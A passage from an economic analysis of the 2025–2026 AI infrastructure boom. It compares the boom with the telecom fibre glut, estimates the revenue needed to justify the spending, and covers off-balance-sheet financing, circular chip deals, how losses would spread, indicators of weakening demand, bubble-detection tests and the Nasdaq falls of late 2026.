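Doms expected telecom capital expenditure to recover slightly in 2003, to more than $55 billion, and Noam says the industry stabilised in 2004. In July 2001, Coffman and Odlyzko had predicted a rough balance between supply and demand within a few years if traffic kept doubling. Traffic kept growing, but more slowly, and by about 2008 Odlyzko put American growth at 50–60% a year.

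It is hard to say when demand caught up, because the equipment in use can fill up while most strands stay dark. Suppose a carrier uses a tenth of its strands and its traffic doubles every year. If each strand's capacity stays the same, the carrier will need all its strands in 3.3 years. But Doms estimates that the capacity of the best equipment was still growing by almost 60% a year after 2000. If the carrier's equipment improves that fast, the number of strands it needs grows by only 25% a year:

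2/1.6 = 1.25, and ln 10 / ln 1.25 ≈ 10.3 years

If traffic growth then slows to 60% a year, the carrier never needs another strand. Some fibre could therefore remain surplus permanently, even if traffic grew very fast and the industry as a whole recovered.

Customers and later entrants gained from the low prices. US LEC, a local carrier in North Carolina, leased cheap long-haul lines wherever its customers needed them, then moved the traffic to its own network once there was enough of it to make the move profitable. Cheap long-distance capacity also helped online video, which became popular after YouTube started in 2005, though home broadband had to spread first. Basis Point Insight's *The AI Bubble’s Shaky Math* notes that fibre from the boom still works.

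The original shareholders got little of this benefit. American bankruptcies typically cancelled a company's old shares, according to Caslon, and bondholders exchanged their bonds for a stake in the reorganised business. Atkinson told Gerena that buyers could get assets for "one cent on the dollar". Global Crossing agreed in August 2002 to sell a majority stake to Asian investors for $250 million, less than a tenth of the early estimate for its undersea network.

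The industry also became more concentrated, as Noam had predicted. By 2017, CenturyLink owned the networks of four of the seven companies that had owned more than 10,000 route miles in 2000: Qwest, Level 3, Williams and Broadwing. Verizon bought the reorganised WorldCom, and SBC bought AT&T and took its name. T-Mobile, which had acquired Sprint, sold Sprint's long-haul business in 2023 for one dollar and agreed to pay the buyer $700 million for services.

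### The comparison with AI

O'Trakoun (2025), in *Seeing Double*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, compares investment since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 with the telecom boom from early 1995. Both series cover ten quarters of growth and allow for inflation:

| | Telecoms, early 1995 to mid-1997 | AI-related, late 2022 to mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment (including software for AI) | +37% | +23% |
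| Buildings | +8% | +192% |

O'Trakoun describes equipment investment as growing similarly in the AI and telecom booms, but notes that data-centre construction took off much sooner than telecom construction, which surged only in 1999. The equipment comparison is weak because the AI series covers all information-processing equipment and software, including a shop's new tills and a bank's payroll program. Spending on AI itself has probably grown much faster than the series as a whole. The series' breadth is also partly why AI-related investment looks about 100 times as large as investment in communications equipment. The data-centre figures are more informative, although data centres also do work unrelated to AI.

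The result also depends on the starting dates. O'Trakoun's alignment matches the end of 2026 to early 1999, a year before annual telecom capital expenditure peaked. Moving the start of the AI boom a year earlier or later would match the end of 2026 to a different stage of the telecom boom, so the comparison cannot predict when AI investment will peak.

O'Trakoun concludes that demand eventually caught up with telecom capacity and that the investment "did not go to waste", but gives no date or figures. This may be true for the country as a whole, since Americans got cheap long-distance capacity that they later used. But investors whose shares had become worthless in 2002 did not benefit, because other people owned the networks by the time demand recovered.

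## What AI spending must earn, and who bears the loss if it does not

In 2020 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had combined capital expenditure of about $97 billion, and by 2025 their yearly total had passed $400 billion. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time. Alphabet's record third quarter was equivalent to about $206 billion a year.

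Forecasts for later years differ widely. Ma's *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (2026) estimates $1 trillion or more for 2027 and says many forecasters expect spending to stay above $1 trillion for several years. But Vicky Redwood of the consulting firm Capital Economics expects a fall of about 10% in 2028. The credit-rating agency S&P estimates that six companies will spend over $7 trillion on data centres and AI from 2025 to 2030, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). If they spend about $2.2 trillion of that in the first three years, they would have to average $1.6 trillion a year in the last three, nearly twice what Redwood's forecast implies for 2028.

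Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the American AI build-out will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. He calculates that this would be larger relative to the economy than America's canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecom booms. It would be about the same size as Britain's Railway Mania. By Odlyzko's figures, British railway investment averaged 3.8% of GDP from 1844 to 1851.

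Companies report their spending on equipment far more clearly than their income from AI. Google Cloud's revenue combines AI with ordinary storage and computing, and some of it comes from Anthropic, which Alphabet partly owns. Roger Montgomery estimates that revenue from all AI products is just under $250 billion a year. External revenue is probably lower, because some buyers are spending investors' money.

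### A break-even sum

Suppose firms spend $800 billion, with 60% going on chips that last five years and 40% on buildings and power equipment that last 20. Suppose also that investors require a return of 10% a year, and that the firms keep half their revenue after running costs such as electricity and staff (a cash margin of 50%).

| $ billion a year | Chips last five years | Chips last three years |
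|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of chips | 96 | 160 |
| Depreciation of buildings and power equipment | 16 | 16 |
| 10% return on $800 billion | 80 | 80 |
| Cash needed after running costs | 192 | 256 |
| Revenue needed | 384 | 512 |

One year's spending therefore requires $384 billion of revenue a year, or $512 billion if the chips last only three years. Both figures exceed Montgomery's estimate for the whole industry.

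The margin matters as much as the life of the chips. With five-year chips, the firms need $640 billion in revenue at a 30% margin but $274 billion at 70%. The mix of equipment makes less difference. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI campus drawing 200 megawatts costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. If two-thirds of the $800 billion went on chips, the firms would need $400 billion in revenue.

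This calculation is too strict in one respect, because it charges 10% on the full $800 billion every year, even as the equipment wears out. Equal yearly payments that recover each asset's cost over its life, with 10% interest, come to $164 billion instead of $192 billion. At a 50% margin, that requires $328 billion of revenue a year, or about 41 cents for every dollar spent.

The revenue firms need grows as they keep buying. If they spend $400 billion in 2025, $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2029, by 2030 they would need about $1.7 trillion of revenue a year to pay for it, roughly seven times Montgomery's figure.

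Redwood's estimate is higher. She calculates that AI revenue from external customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify the spending that many forecasters expect. Ma's article does not give Redwood's starting figure or the return she assumes, so the two estimates are only roughly comparable.

*'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'* (Ma, 2026) reports a calculation by the research firm Gartner that owners of AI data centres need cumulative revenue of $8.5 trillion through 2030 to cover their investment, financing costs and a 12% return. If the period starts in 2026 with revenue of $250 billion, revenue would have to double every year and reach about $4.5 trillion in 2030. Counting revenue only through 2030 may make the requirement too strict, because a building finished in 2029 can earn money for decades.

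All these estimates also count spending that has little to do with selling AI. Meta uses much of its equipment to choose which posts and advertisements people see, so part of its return will come from advertising. Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses. The hyperscalers could therefore earn a good return even if AI sales fell well short of a tenfold rise.

### The case for tenfold growth

If revenue grows tenfold between 2026 and 2030, it grows an average of 78% a year. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so a large business can grow that fast for at least one year. Google Cloud's customers include model developers funded by investors, so its growth is only partial evidence about external revenue.

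The market could be large enough for AI firms to earn ten times Montgomery's figure, or $2.5 trillion, which is about 2% of the world's yearly output. Businesses pay tens of trillions of dollars in wages, and AI firms could reach $2.5 trillion by taking over a small part of the work those wages pay for.

Productivity gains alone are unlikely to provide that much revenue. Redwood expects AI to raise American productivity by about 1% a year for several years. In a $32 trillion economy, four years of this would add about $1.3 trillion to yearly output, and customers would keep some of the gain. But AI revenue can exceed the productivity gain when AI replaces something customers already pay for. If a company replaces $100 of customer-service work with $60 of AI, it saves $40 and the AI firm takes in $60. Redwood therefore says tenfold growth is possible but would mean far more disruption to existing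 businesses and jobs than AI has caused so far.

Revenue can grow even as prices fall. The economist Storm reports in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* that the cost of processing a million tokens (fragments of words) fell from $20 in late 2022 to about $0.40 in August 2025. Over roughly the same period, a typical business query grew from about 220 tokens to 22,000. On these figures, the cost per query doubled from about 0.44 to 0.88 cents, even though each token became 98% cheaper.

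Storm sees this as bad news because AI firms must pay for the extra computing and customers can switch to cheaper Chinese models. He is right that higher use does not guarantee a profit. But his late-2025 argument that customers would not pay enough relied partly on surveys of companies that were still trying AI out, and revenue has grown quickly since. The strongest reason for doubt now is how much more revenue has to grow, since each further year of 78% growth requires more new spending from customers than the year before.

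### How long chips earn money

The evidence on chip lifetimes is mostly accounting estimates and opinions. Storm argues that AI chips risk becoming obsolete within two or three years because Nvidia releases a better generation every year. He gives servers and networking equipment a life of three to five years. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) puts the useful life of AI hardware at four to six years.

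In January 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers in its accounts from six years to five, citing faster progress in AI. That same month, Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years. Chips that cost $480 billion reduce reported profit by $80 billion a year if a company spreads their cost over six years, but by $160 billion a year if it spreads the cost over three.

Old chips can stay busy for a long time. Amin Vahdat, who leads Google's AI infrastructure, said in late 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were in full use. But a busy chip may earn very little. Suppose a rack of chips brings in $1.2 million a year and costs $0.2 million to run. If better chips push the price of computing down by two-thirds, the old rack brings in only $0.4 million, and its owner's income after running costs falls by 80%, from $1 million to $0.2 million. The owner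 should still keep the rack running, because it brings in more than it costs to run.

A shortage of electricity can shorten a chip's useful life. Suppose a new rack costs $4 million, lasts five years and does three times the work of the old one on the same power. An owner with spare power can run both racks. Without spare power, the owner must choose between them. If computing still sells at its original price, replacing the old rack raises yearly income by $2.4 million. Over five years, that is worth about $9 million at a 10% discount rate, which is more than the new rack's price, so the owner should scrap the old rack even though it still works. A shortage of new chips has the opposite effect, because customers will then pay for old ones.

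Unlike railway track or fibre, chips may not outlast a glut. Suppose an AI company has twice the capacity it needs and demand grows 20% a year. Demand will catch up in 3.8 years, when chips that last five years are nearly worn out. The buildings and power connections would still be usable, but they make up only about a third of the cost of an AI campus.

Short chip lives also help the industry recover from a glut. If owners had chips of evenly spread ages and stopped buying more, they would retire a fifth of their original capacity each year. In the same example, the surplus would disappear in about 20 months. An AI glut could therefore end sooner than a railway glut, even if it destroyed investors' money faster.

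### Debt, leases and guarantees

The European Central Bank (ECB) reviewed the financing of AI in November 2026. Free cash flow turned negative at most hyperscalers that year, according to *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026). The hyperscalers issued more than $200 billion of bonds in the American market alone, rivalling financial companies as the largest issuers.

A wider count by the Federal Reserve includes other companies that borrow to build AI infrastructure. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports that the companies in this count had issued over $680 billion of debt in 2026 by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Over the same period, AI's share of bonds issued by financially strong companies outside the financial sector rose from under 6% to about 31%.

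Much of the build-out does not appear as debt on the hyperscalers' balance sheets. A hyperscaler can promise to rent a data centre that another company will build. The builder uses the promised rent as backing to borrow from banks, bond investors or private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. Under American accounting rules, the hyperscaler does not record the lease as a liability until it starts to use the building. The ECB calls such promises "debt-like in economic terms" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

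The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80% of the venture that built Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, which kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet. The venture's bonds had a strong A+ rating and yielded 6.58%. Meta's first lease lasts only four years, although Meta can renew it.

A short lease would normally worry lenders, so the tenant may add a residual-value guarantee, a promise to pay if the property is later worth less than an agreed amount. If a tenant guarantees $20 billion and leaves a site worth $12 billion, it pays the owner $8 billion. Companies do not record some of these guarantees as liabilities, and Shaping Tomorrow gives a $28 billion guarantee by Meta as an example.

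The ECB estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of 2026, well above the liabilities on their balance sheets. Using a different method, the Federal Reserve counted over $3 trillion at seven companies. Its total includes leases that have yet to start, guarantees, and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer must pay even for what it does not use. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that these commitments grew faster than the companies' debt.

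These totals measure possible future payments, not hidden losses. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) uses the seven companies' filings to show that most of the $3 trillion consists of their own leases and orders. Guarantees for other companies make up about 4%, or roughly $120 billion. The Federal Reserve's figure is also an undiscounted maximum. If the companies paid $3 trillion evenly over 15 years, the payments would be worth about $2.1 trillion today at a discount rate of 5%.

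The companies will also get buildings and chips for most of this money. But they have promised to pay before knowing how much computing customers will want. If growth slows, a firm that buys equipment year by year can stop buying, while one with a 15-year lease must keep paying.

Colliander reports that the debts often last longer than the chips they pay for. Suppose a firm borrows $10 billion over ten years to buy five-year chips and repays $1 billion of the loan each year. When the chips wear out, it still owes $5 billion and must find money for new chips. Alphabet could repay such a loan from its advertising profits, but a neocloud would depend on renting out the next set of chips.

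Lenders have begun to charge for these risks. The ECB found that hyperscalers were paying more to borrow than other companies with the same credit rating, especially on long-term bonds. The ECB suggests that investors may consider the ratings too generous. Another explanation is that these companies have issued a large volume of new bonds. Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, told members of the European Parliament that this had raised the hyperscalers' borrowing costs, with only small and temporary effects on similar companies.

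### One circular deal

OpenAI's agreement with the chipmaker AMD in October 2025 tied chip purchases to a share price:

1. OpenAI agreed to buy enough AMD chips over several years to draw 6 gigawatts of power.
2. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for one cent each.
3. OpenAI receives this right in stages as it takes delivery of chips and as AMD's share price reaches a series of targets, the last of them $600.
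4. OpenAI can sell the shares it receives and use the money to pay for more chips.

At $600 a share, OpenAI's stake in AMD would be worth $96 billion. Computing equipment for 6 gigawatts would cost about $168 billion at the price Van Nieuwerburgh estimates for Nvidia systems. If AMD's equipment cost the same, the shares could pay for more than half of it. AMD's other shareholders would bear that cost, because each would own a smaller part of the company.

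If AMD's share price stays too low, OpenAI gets fewer AMD shares and must raise more of the money for chips elsewhere. Investors may be reluctant to provide it then, so a fall in AMD's share price could reduce demand for AMD's chips.

The ECB says circular deals "inflate the expected revenues of both the chipmaker and the service provider". ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić adds in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that such deals make underlying demand hard to gauge. Storm describes several such ties. In late 2025 Nvidia owned about 5% of the AI cloud provider CoreWeave, which bought Nvidia's chips and rented computing power to Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft was also an investor in OpenAI.

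Defenders can reasonably call these deals ordinary supplier finance. Carmakers lend to people who buy their cars, and they know better than a bank what a used car will sell for. AMD's offer resembles a discount for a large order, paid in shares, and it won a customer in a market that Nvidia dominates. American accounting rules also require a supplier to deduct the value of such shares, measured when it grants them, from its reported revenue. OpenAI can use the chips to serve paying customers no matter who helped fund the chips.

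Chipmakers' financing of AI companies differs most from car loans in its lack of diversification. A carmaker lends to millions of drivers, who are unlikely to all default at once, while a chipmaker may depend on a handful of AI companies. If one fails, the chipmaker loses both a customer and its investment, as Lucent did with Winstar. Chipmakers also often guarantee the value of chips that smaller companies use as security for loans. The Federal Reserve warns that they could therefore lose much more in a downturn than their recorded liabilities. Nvidia's largest guarantee, for a campus in Ohio, covers up to $105 billion, but it shrinks over 20 years, and Nvidia pays only if a tenant fails or stops paying, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

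### How losses spread

The ECB says AI shares could disappoint investors if funding becomes harder to obtain or cheaper models challenge today's leaders. Who would bear the losses depends on how a company paid for its equipment:

| Arrangement | Who loses first | Who may lose next |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler builds with its own cash | Its shareholders | – |
| Hyperscaler issues bonds | Its shareholders | Bondholders |
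| Hyperscaler rents from a separate owner | Hyperscaler, until the lease ends | Owner and its lenders, unless the hyperscaler gave a guarantee |
| Neocloud borrows against chips | Its shareholders | Lenders, or a chipmaker that guaranteed the chips' value |
| Supplier invests in a model developer | Developer's shareholders, including the supplier | Companies that rent computing to the developer |

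Suppose the owner of a $10 billion data centre has borrowed $8 billion and loses its tenant. If the site sells for $5 billion, the owner loses $2 billion and the lenders lose $3 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that separate ownership can raise the debt on each site even when the hyperscaler's own debt looks low.

Lenders can also suffer when investors who borrowed to buy AI shares have to sell. Suppose a fund has $10 billion of its own money, borrows another $10 billion and puts all $20 billion into AI shares. If the shares fall 30%, they are worth $14 billion, and the fund has $4 billion left after its debt. To restore its original ratio of debt to its own money, it must sell $6 billion of shares and repay debt, and the sale pushes prices down further. In July 2026 the American hedge fund Situational Awareness came close to collapse after borrowing to bet on AI. Colliander reports that the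 money it managed dropped from about $45 billion to $10 billion.

Banks are less exposed than funds, but losses could still reach them. In the euro area, American technology and AI companies make up 16% to 26% of the shares held by non-bank investors, and Vujčić warns that banks have close links to these investors. The largest American banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to AI, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That figure is an upper limit because it includes lending to large technology firms and electricity companies, most of which could repay even if AI disappointed. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said complex financing could make it harder for investors to tell who bears the losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

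Small investors have taken on more of the risk too. ECB staff estimate that companies going public in America will raise about $212 billion in 2026, up from $44 billion in 2025. The ECB warns that large share offerings can pass risks on to less informed buyers, including households.

Higher borrowing costs would hurt neoclouds sooner than hyperscalers. A firm that borrows $10 billion to buy chips and repays it over their five-year life must pay lenders about $2.5 billion a year at 8% interest and $2.8 billion at 12%. If the chips earn $2.7 billion a year after running costs, the higher rate turns a profit into a loss. In October 2026, investors became worried about CoreWeave, a neocloud, and the price of insuring its debt against default jumped. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which owns CoreWeave shares, said CoreWeave needed no financial support. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike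 Intrator, told staff that its signed contracts would more than cover its debts. Such contracts protect lenders only if the customers can pay, so a contract with Microsoft is worth more than one with a developer that depends on new investment.

A fall in share prices can force a model developer to cut research without affecting its customers. Suppose a developer earns $30 billion a year from customers, spends $25 billion serving them and spends $40 billion on training and research. It needs the remaining $35 billion from investors. If investors stop funding it, it can afford only $5 billion of training and research, a cut of almost 90%, even though its revenue has not changed.

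If the developer has promised to rent the computing for years, it must renegotiate or default. The cloud company then loses income but still owes rent on its buildings. Van Nieuwerburgh observes that leading AI developers in effect rely on the hyperscalers' creditworthiness to get data centres built. If a hyperscaler can cover the shortfall from its other businesses, its shareholders bear the loss rather than the lenders. The outcome could look more like the telecom bankruptcies if a neocloud has to cover it.

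### Effects on the wider economy

Redwood expects the end of the boom to slow the American economy without causing a severe downturn. AI investment added 0.3 percentage points to American GDP growth in 2025, and she expects growth to fall by roughly that much as investment levels off. A 10% fall in investment would then take about 0.1% off GDP.

The effect is small partly because America imports much of the equipment. Ten per cent of $1 trillion is $100 billion, or about 0.3% of American GDP. If two-thirds of that would have been spent on imports, domestic production would fall by 0.1% of GDP. The exporting countries would suffer more. Redwood expects growth in 2027 to be about 3 percentage points lower in Taiwan and 1 point lower in South Korea.

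A fall in share prices could do more damage to the American economy than the fall in investment. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a research group in Washington, says both would reduce spending directly and fragile financing could amplify the effects. Redwood estimates that the past year's rise in share prices added about 0.4% to GDP because wealthier households spent more, and that a sell-off could take away a similar amount. In early November 2026 she forecast that the S&P 500 would fall 12% by the end of 2027, leaving it 17% below its October peak. If investment stopped adding to growth in the same year that households cut back, growth would be about 0.7 percentage points lower.

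Van Nieuwerburgh gives investment a much larger role. "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers," he told Columbia Business School. His claim is hard to reconcile with Redwood's estimate of 0.3 points unless the rest of the economy was barely growing. Such estimates depend heavily on whether the analyst subtracts imported chips and whether the analyst assumes that other industries would have used the same workers and money.

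Her forecast of a 10% fall is mild by historical standards. British railway investment fell 70% in three years, and American telecom companies cut theirs by 60% in two. If a 10% fall takes 0.1% off GDP, a 60% fall would take off about 0.6%, before counting losses at lenders or lower household spending. Redwood has reasons to expect a smaller fall, since hyperscalers must replace worn-out equipment and still fear falling behind their rivals. They also have large profits from other businesses, which the telecom companies did not.

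### AI progress with less investment

If AI investment fell, computing capacity would grow more slowly long before it shrank. Suppose 60% of capital expenditure goes on chips that last five years. If firms spent $400 billion in 2025, $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, they would own chips that cost $1,320 billion by the end of 2027, excluding any bought before 2025. That would be 83% more than a year earlier. If spending then fell 10% in 2028, firms would still add $540 billion of chips, an increase of 41%.

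If firms instead cut spending by 60% in 2028 and kept it there, their stock of chips would grow 18% that year and stop growing in 2030. It would begin to shrink in 2031, as the many chips bought in 2026 wore out. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so computing power would hold up better than the stock of chips. AI firms could also move computing from training to serving customers, which would protect current use but leave less computing for developing future models.

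Better methods can partly make up for fewer chips. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computing a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, the same chips achieve 2.8 times as much after a year. Adding 83% more chips over that year raises the multiple to 5.2, while adding 41% more raises it to 4.

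This calculation probably understates how much progress depends on investment. Researchers need computing to run the experiments that lead to better methods. The Epoch study also found that growth in computing had contributed more to progress than better methods had. A developer that loses its funding may also lose its staff. Google DeepMind and Meta could keep training new models with advertising money, while independent developers would have to cut back or find a buyer. A bust could therefore leave fewer companies advancing AI.

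Cheap computing after a bust could help universities and smaller firms, as cheap fibre helped later internet companies. People could also keep finding uses for existing models. Redwood expects AI use and productivity to keep growing, and firms to keep adding enough capacity to support that growth.

If a slowdown in investment delays better models, it could also delay the revenue that investors are counting on. Tenfold growth probably requires AI to take over much more paid work than it does now, and today's models may not be good enough for that. Firms that cut spending to protect their cash flow could then earn less than expected from their existing data centres, which would justify another cut.

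## Telling a fall in valuations from a fall in demand

AI shares can fall because investors will pay less for the same expected profits, because customers are buying less AI, or both. Share prices alone are not enough to tell these causes apart. Analysts can narrow the question by splitting a price change into its parts, and can then answer much of it with evidence about rents, contracts and use.

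### Earnings and the multiple

A share's price equals its expected earnings multiplied by its valuation multiple, so the change in the multiple is

(1 + change in price)/(1 + change in expected earnings) − 1

If a share's price falls 20% while expected earnings rise 10%, its price-to-expected-earnings multiple falls 27% (0.80/1.10 − 1 = −27%). Investors expect the company to earn more but pay less for each dollar of those earnings. If expected earnings had also fallen 20%, the multiple would have stayed the same, and lower earnings forecasts would explain the whole fall in price.

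The calculation must use earnings per share. If a company's profit rises 10% but it issues 5% more shares, its earnings per share rise only 4.8%. The difference matters when companies sell shares to pay for data centres. Meta announced plans in October 2026 to raise $95 billion by selling shares, according to Ma's *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (2026).

Debt can turn a modest change in a company's value into a large change in the value of its shares. Suppose a business is worth $100 billion and owes $50 billion. If its value falls 20%, to $80 billion, the shareholders' stake falls from $50 billion to $30 billion, a loss of 40%. For a company that borrows as heavily as a neocloud, it is better to compare earnings with the combined value of its shares and debt than with the value of its shares alone.

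A lower multiple can reflect weaker expected demand as well as a higher discount rate. If the discount rate is 10% and payments to shareholders grow 6% a year for ever, a share is worth 25 times next year's payment. That multiple falls 27%, to 18.2, if either the discount rate rises to 11.5% or long-run growth slows to 4.5%. Investors who expect customers to lose interest in three years can therefore push the multiple down while forecasts for next year keep rising.

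### Price and quantity

Revenue equals price multiplied by quantity. If the price of a unit of AI output falls 60% and use triples, revenue rises 20% (0.4 × 3 = 1.2). If use only doubles, revenue falls 20%. Use has to grow 2.5-fold to keep revenue level, so a company can report record use and falling revenue in the same quarter.

Price and quantity together also help to show whether customers or suppliers caused a change:

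| Price | Paid use | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Demand grew faster than capacity |
| Down | Up | Capacity grew faster than demand, or computing became cheaper to supply |
| Down | Down | Demand fell |
| Up | Down | Capacity shrank, or sellers ended a subsidy |

A fall in demand may at first show up only in the price. Suppose a company rents out 1,000 chips at $3 an hour each, and each costs $0.50 an hour to run. If demand falls, the company would rather cut the price to $2 than leave chips idle, because $2 still more than covers the running cost. Every chip stays in use, but revenue drops by a third. High utilisation is therefore weak evidence of healthy demand unless prices are holding up too.

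### What to look for in each kind of fall

A valuation correction can happen while capacity is still scarce, or because firms have built too much. The table separates these cases from a fall in demand:

| Indicator | Correction, capacity scarce | Correction, excess capacity | Fall in demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | Stays high | Falls as new sites open | Falls even where nobody is building |
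| Rental prices for old chips | Hold or rise | Fall | Fall |
| Renewals | Customers renew at similar or higher prices | Customers renew at lower prices | Customers leave or rent less |
| Cancellations | Builders drop projects they cannot finance | Builders drop projects they no longer need | Users cancel computing contracts |
| External revenue | Grows | Grows more slowly than use, or falls | Falls |
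| Paid use | Grows | Grows | Falls, or holds only after price cuts |

Britain's railways in the late 1840s fit the middle column because traffic grew while receipts per mile fell. The American long-haul carriers after 2000 also fit it.

Rents for old chips are probably the most useful indicator, because they can change within weeks while the chip stays the same. They need to be compared with the cost of computing on new chips. If new chips reduce that cost by 30% a year, an old chip's rent should fall by about 30% a year even when demand is healthy. A steady rent would then suggest that customers want more computing than suppliers can provide.

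Renewal premiums respond more slowly, because they are the difbetween today's market price and the price at which the customer first signed. Suppose a customer signed at $2 an hour, and the market price then rose to $3 before falling to $2.40. The customer renews at a 20% premium even though the market price has fallen 20% from its peak.

Utilisation has a similar weakness. If a customer rents 1,000 chips for three years and uses only 600, the owner can report that all 1,000 are in paid use. The owner may discover the surplus only when the contract ends and the customer asks for 600.

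### Signals that mislead

Duplicate orders can make demand look larger than it is, as they did for microprocessors in 1995. Deposits are better evidence of demand than requests, because few buyers would pay several deposits for one set of chips.

Circular purchases can be misleading evidence of demand even when the chips are delivered and run all day, because these purchases do not show that anyone outside the industry will pay for what the chips produce.

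Subsidised prices inflate figures on use, and ending the subsidy can make demand appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose an AI company charges 10 million subscribers $20 a month for a service that costs $30 each to provide, so it loses $100 million a month. It then raises the price to $35 and keeps 6 million subscribers. Use falls 40%, but monthly revenue rises from $200 million to $210 million and the company makes a profit of $30 million. Customers value the service as much as they did before, so demand has not fallen. The earlier figures overstated how many people would pay the full cost.

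A backlog is worth only what customers can eventually pay. Suppose a cloud company has signed contracts worth $100 billion. A profitable software company owes $40 billion of this and is almost certain to pay. A developer that depends on investors owes the other $60 billion and has a 70% chance of surviving. The expected value of the backlog is about $82 billion, but the cloud company will receive either about $100 billion or about $40 billion, and it has to order the chips before it knows which.

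### Statistical tests for bubbles

Some economists look for bubbles in the pattern of prices. In their 2026 review, Wang and Chen combine such tests with other evidence in five steps:

1. Measure how much each company depends on AI.
2. Estimate its fundamental value under several scenarios.
3. Test whether its price has grown explosively.
4. Measure hype, using news coverage, search traffic, share issues and similar data.
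5. Check whether revenue can repay the capital expenditure.

For the second step, they define "residual exuberance" as the logarithm of the price minus the logarithm of the estimated fundamental value. A share that trades at $150 when its estimated value is $100 has a residual of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Because the estimate can be wrong, they recommend calculating the residual under several sets of assumptions and comparing similar companies.

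The test for explosive growth fits this equation to a price, or preferably to a valuation ratio or a residual:

Δy_t = α + βy_{t−1} + Σψ_jΔy_{t−j} + ε_t

Here y is the series, Δy_t its latest change, and ε_t random noise. The terms with ψ allow for recent changes. If β is above zero, the further y has risen, the faster it tends to rise. A share with a residual of 0.20 is priced 22% above its estimated value. If β is 0.05 a month and the other terms are zero, that gap grows to 43% after a year and 91% after two. The SADF version repeats the test over longer and longer periods from one starting date and keeps the strongest result. GSADF also varies the starting date, so it can find several episodes in one series.

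Another method, the log-periodic power law (LPPL), looks for growth that accelerates towards a date at which it can no longer continue:

ln p = A + τ^m · (B + C·cos(ω·ln τ − φ))

Here p is the price, τ is the time left until that critical date, and the other letters are constants. The cosine adds swings that become more frequent as the date approaches. Without the swings, the price can still accelerate. If m is 0.5, B is −0.5 and time is in months, the price rises 65% between 16 and nine months before the critical date, another 65% by four months before, and another 65% by one month before. Anyone fitting the curve can adjust the six constants and the date, so it can match many price histories that do not end in a crash. Wang and Chen warn that the fit can be unstable and produce false alarms. A newer variant, HLPPL, adds measures of hype taken from text.

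Wang and Chen propose sorting each part of the industry into one of four classes. A "buildout" has heavy investment that future cash could plausibly support, and a "boom" has fast growth with improving fundamentals. "Bubble risk" means prices have outrun fundamentals. In a "fragile bubble", companies also depend on outside finance while losing more on each sale.

As of May 2026, they judged AI to be "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They thought the largest listed infrastructure companies were best supported by actual revenue. They saw more signs of a bubble in private model developers, application firms with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. But they ran none of the statistical tests they describe, so this is a judgement based on published evidence.

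Even a well-run price test cannot show whether demand is falling. Prices can grow explosively because profits do, and Wang and Chen accept that this is hard to rule out in a young industry. After a 30% fall, a test on prices alone would also give the same result whether customers had left or investors had raised their discount rate. The test cannot predict how an episode will end either, since a high valuation can shrink through years of rising earnings while the price stays flat.

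It would help to check, as they suggest, whether warning signs predict later cuts in earnings forecasts or only falls in price. If only prices fall, investors probably foresaw the profits correctly but overvalued them. If earnings also disappoint, investors misjudged the business itself.

### The falls of October to December 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an index of the shares listed on America's Nasdaq exchange, peaked on 6 October 2026 at about 27,600. It then fell sharply several times:

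| Date | Event | Close | Below peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | Sell-off after votes on data centres | 24,315 | 12% |
| 20 November | End of the worst week since 2020 | 22,618 | 18% |
| 25 November | Nasdaq 100 falls 20% below its record during the day | 23,586 | 15% |
| 27 November | AI shares rebound | 24,130 | 13% |
| 4 December | Report of flat revenue at OpenAI | 24,187 | 12% |

Shares in several AI companies had already fallen sharply in October. Ma reports that Alphabet's fell about 12% the day after its results, the worst day in its history. Shares in CoreWeave, the neocloud, fell more than 40% over the month.

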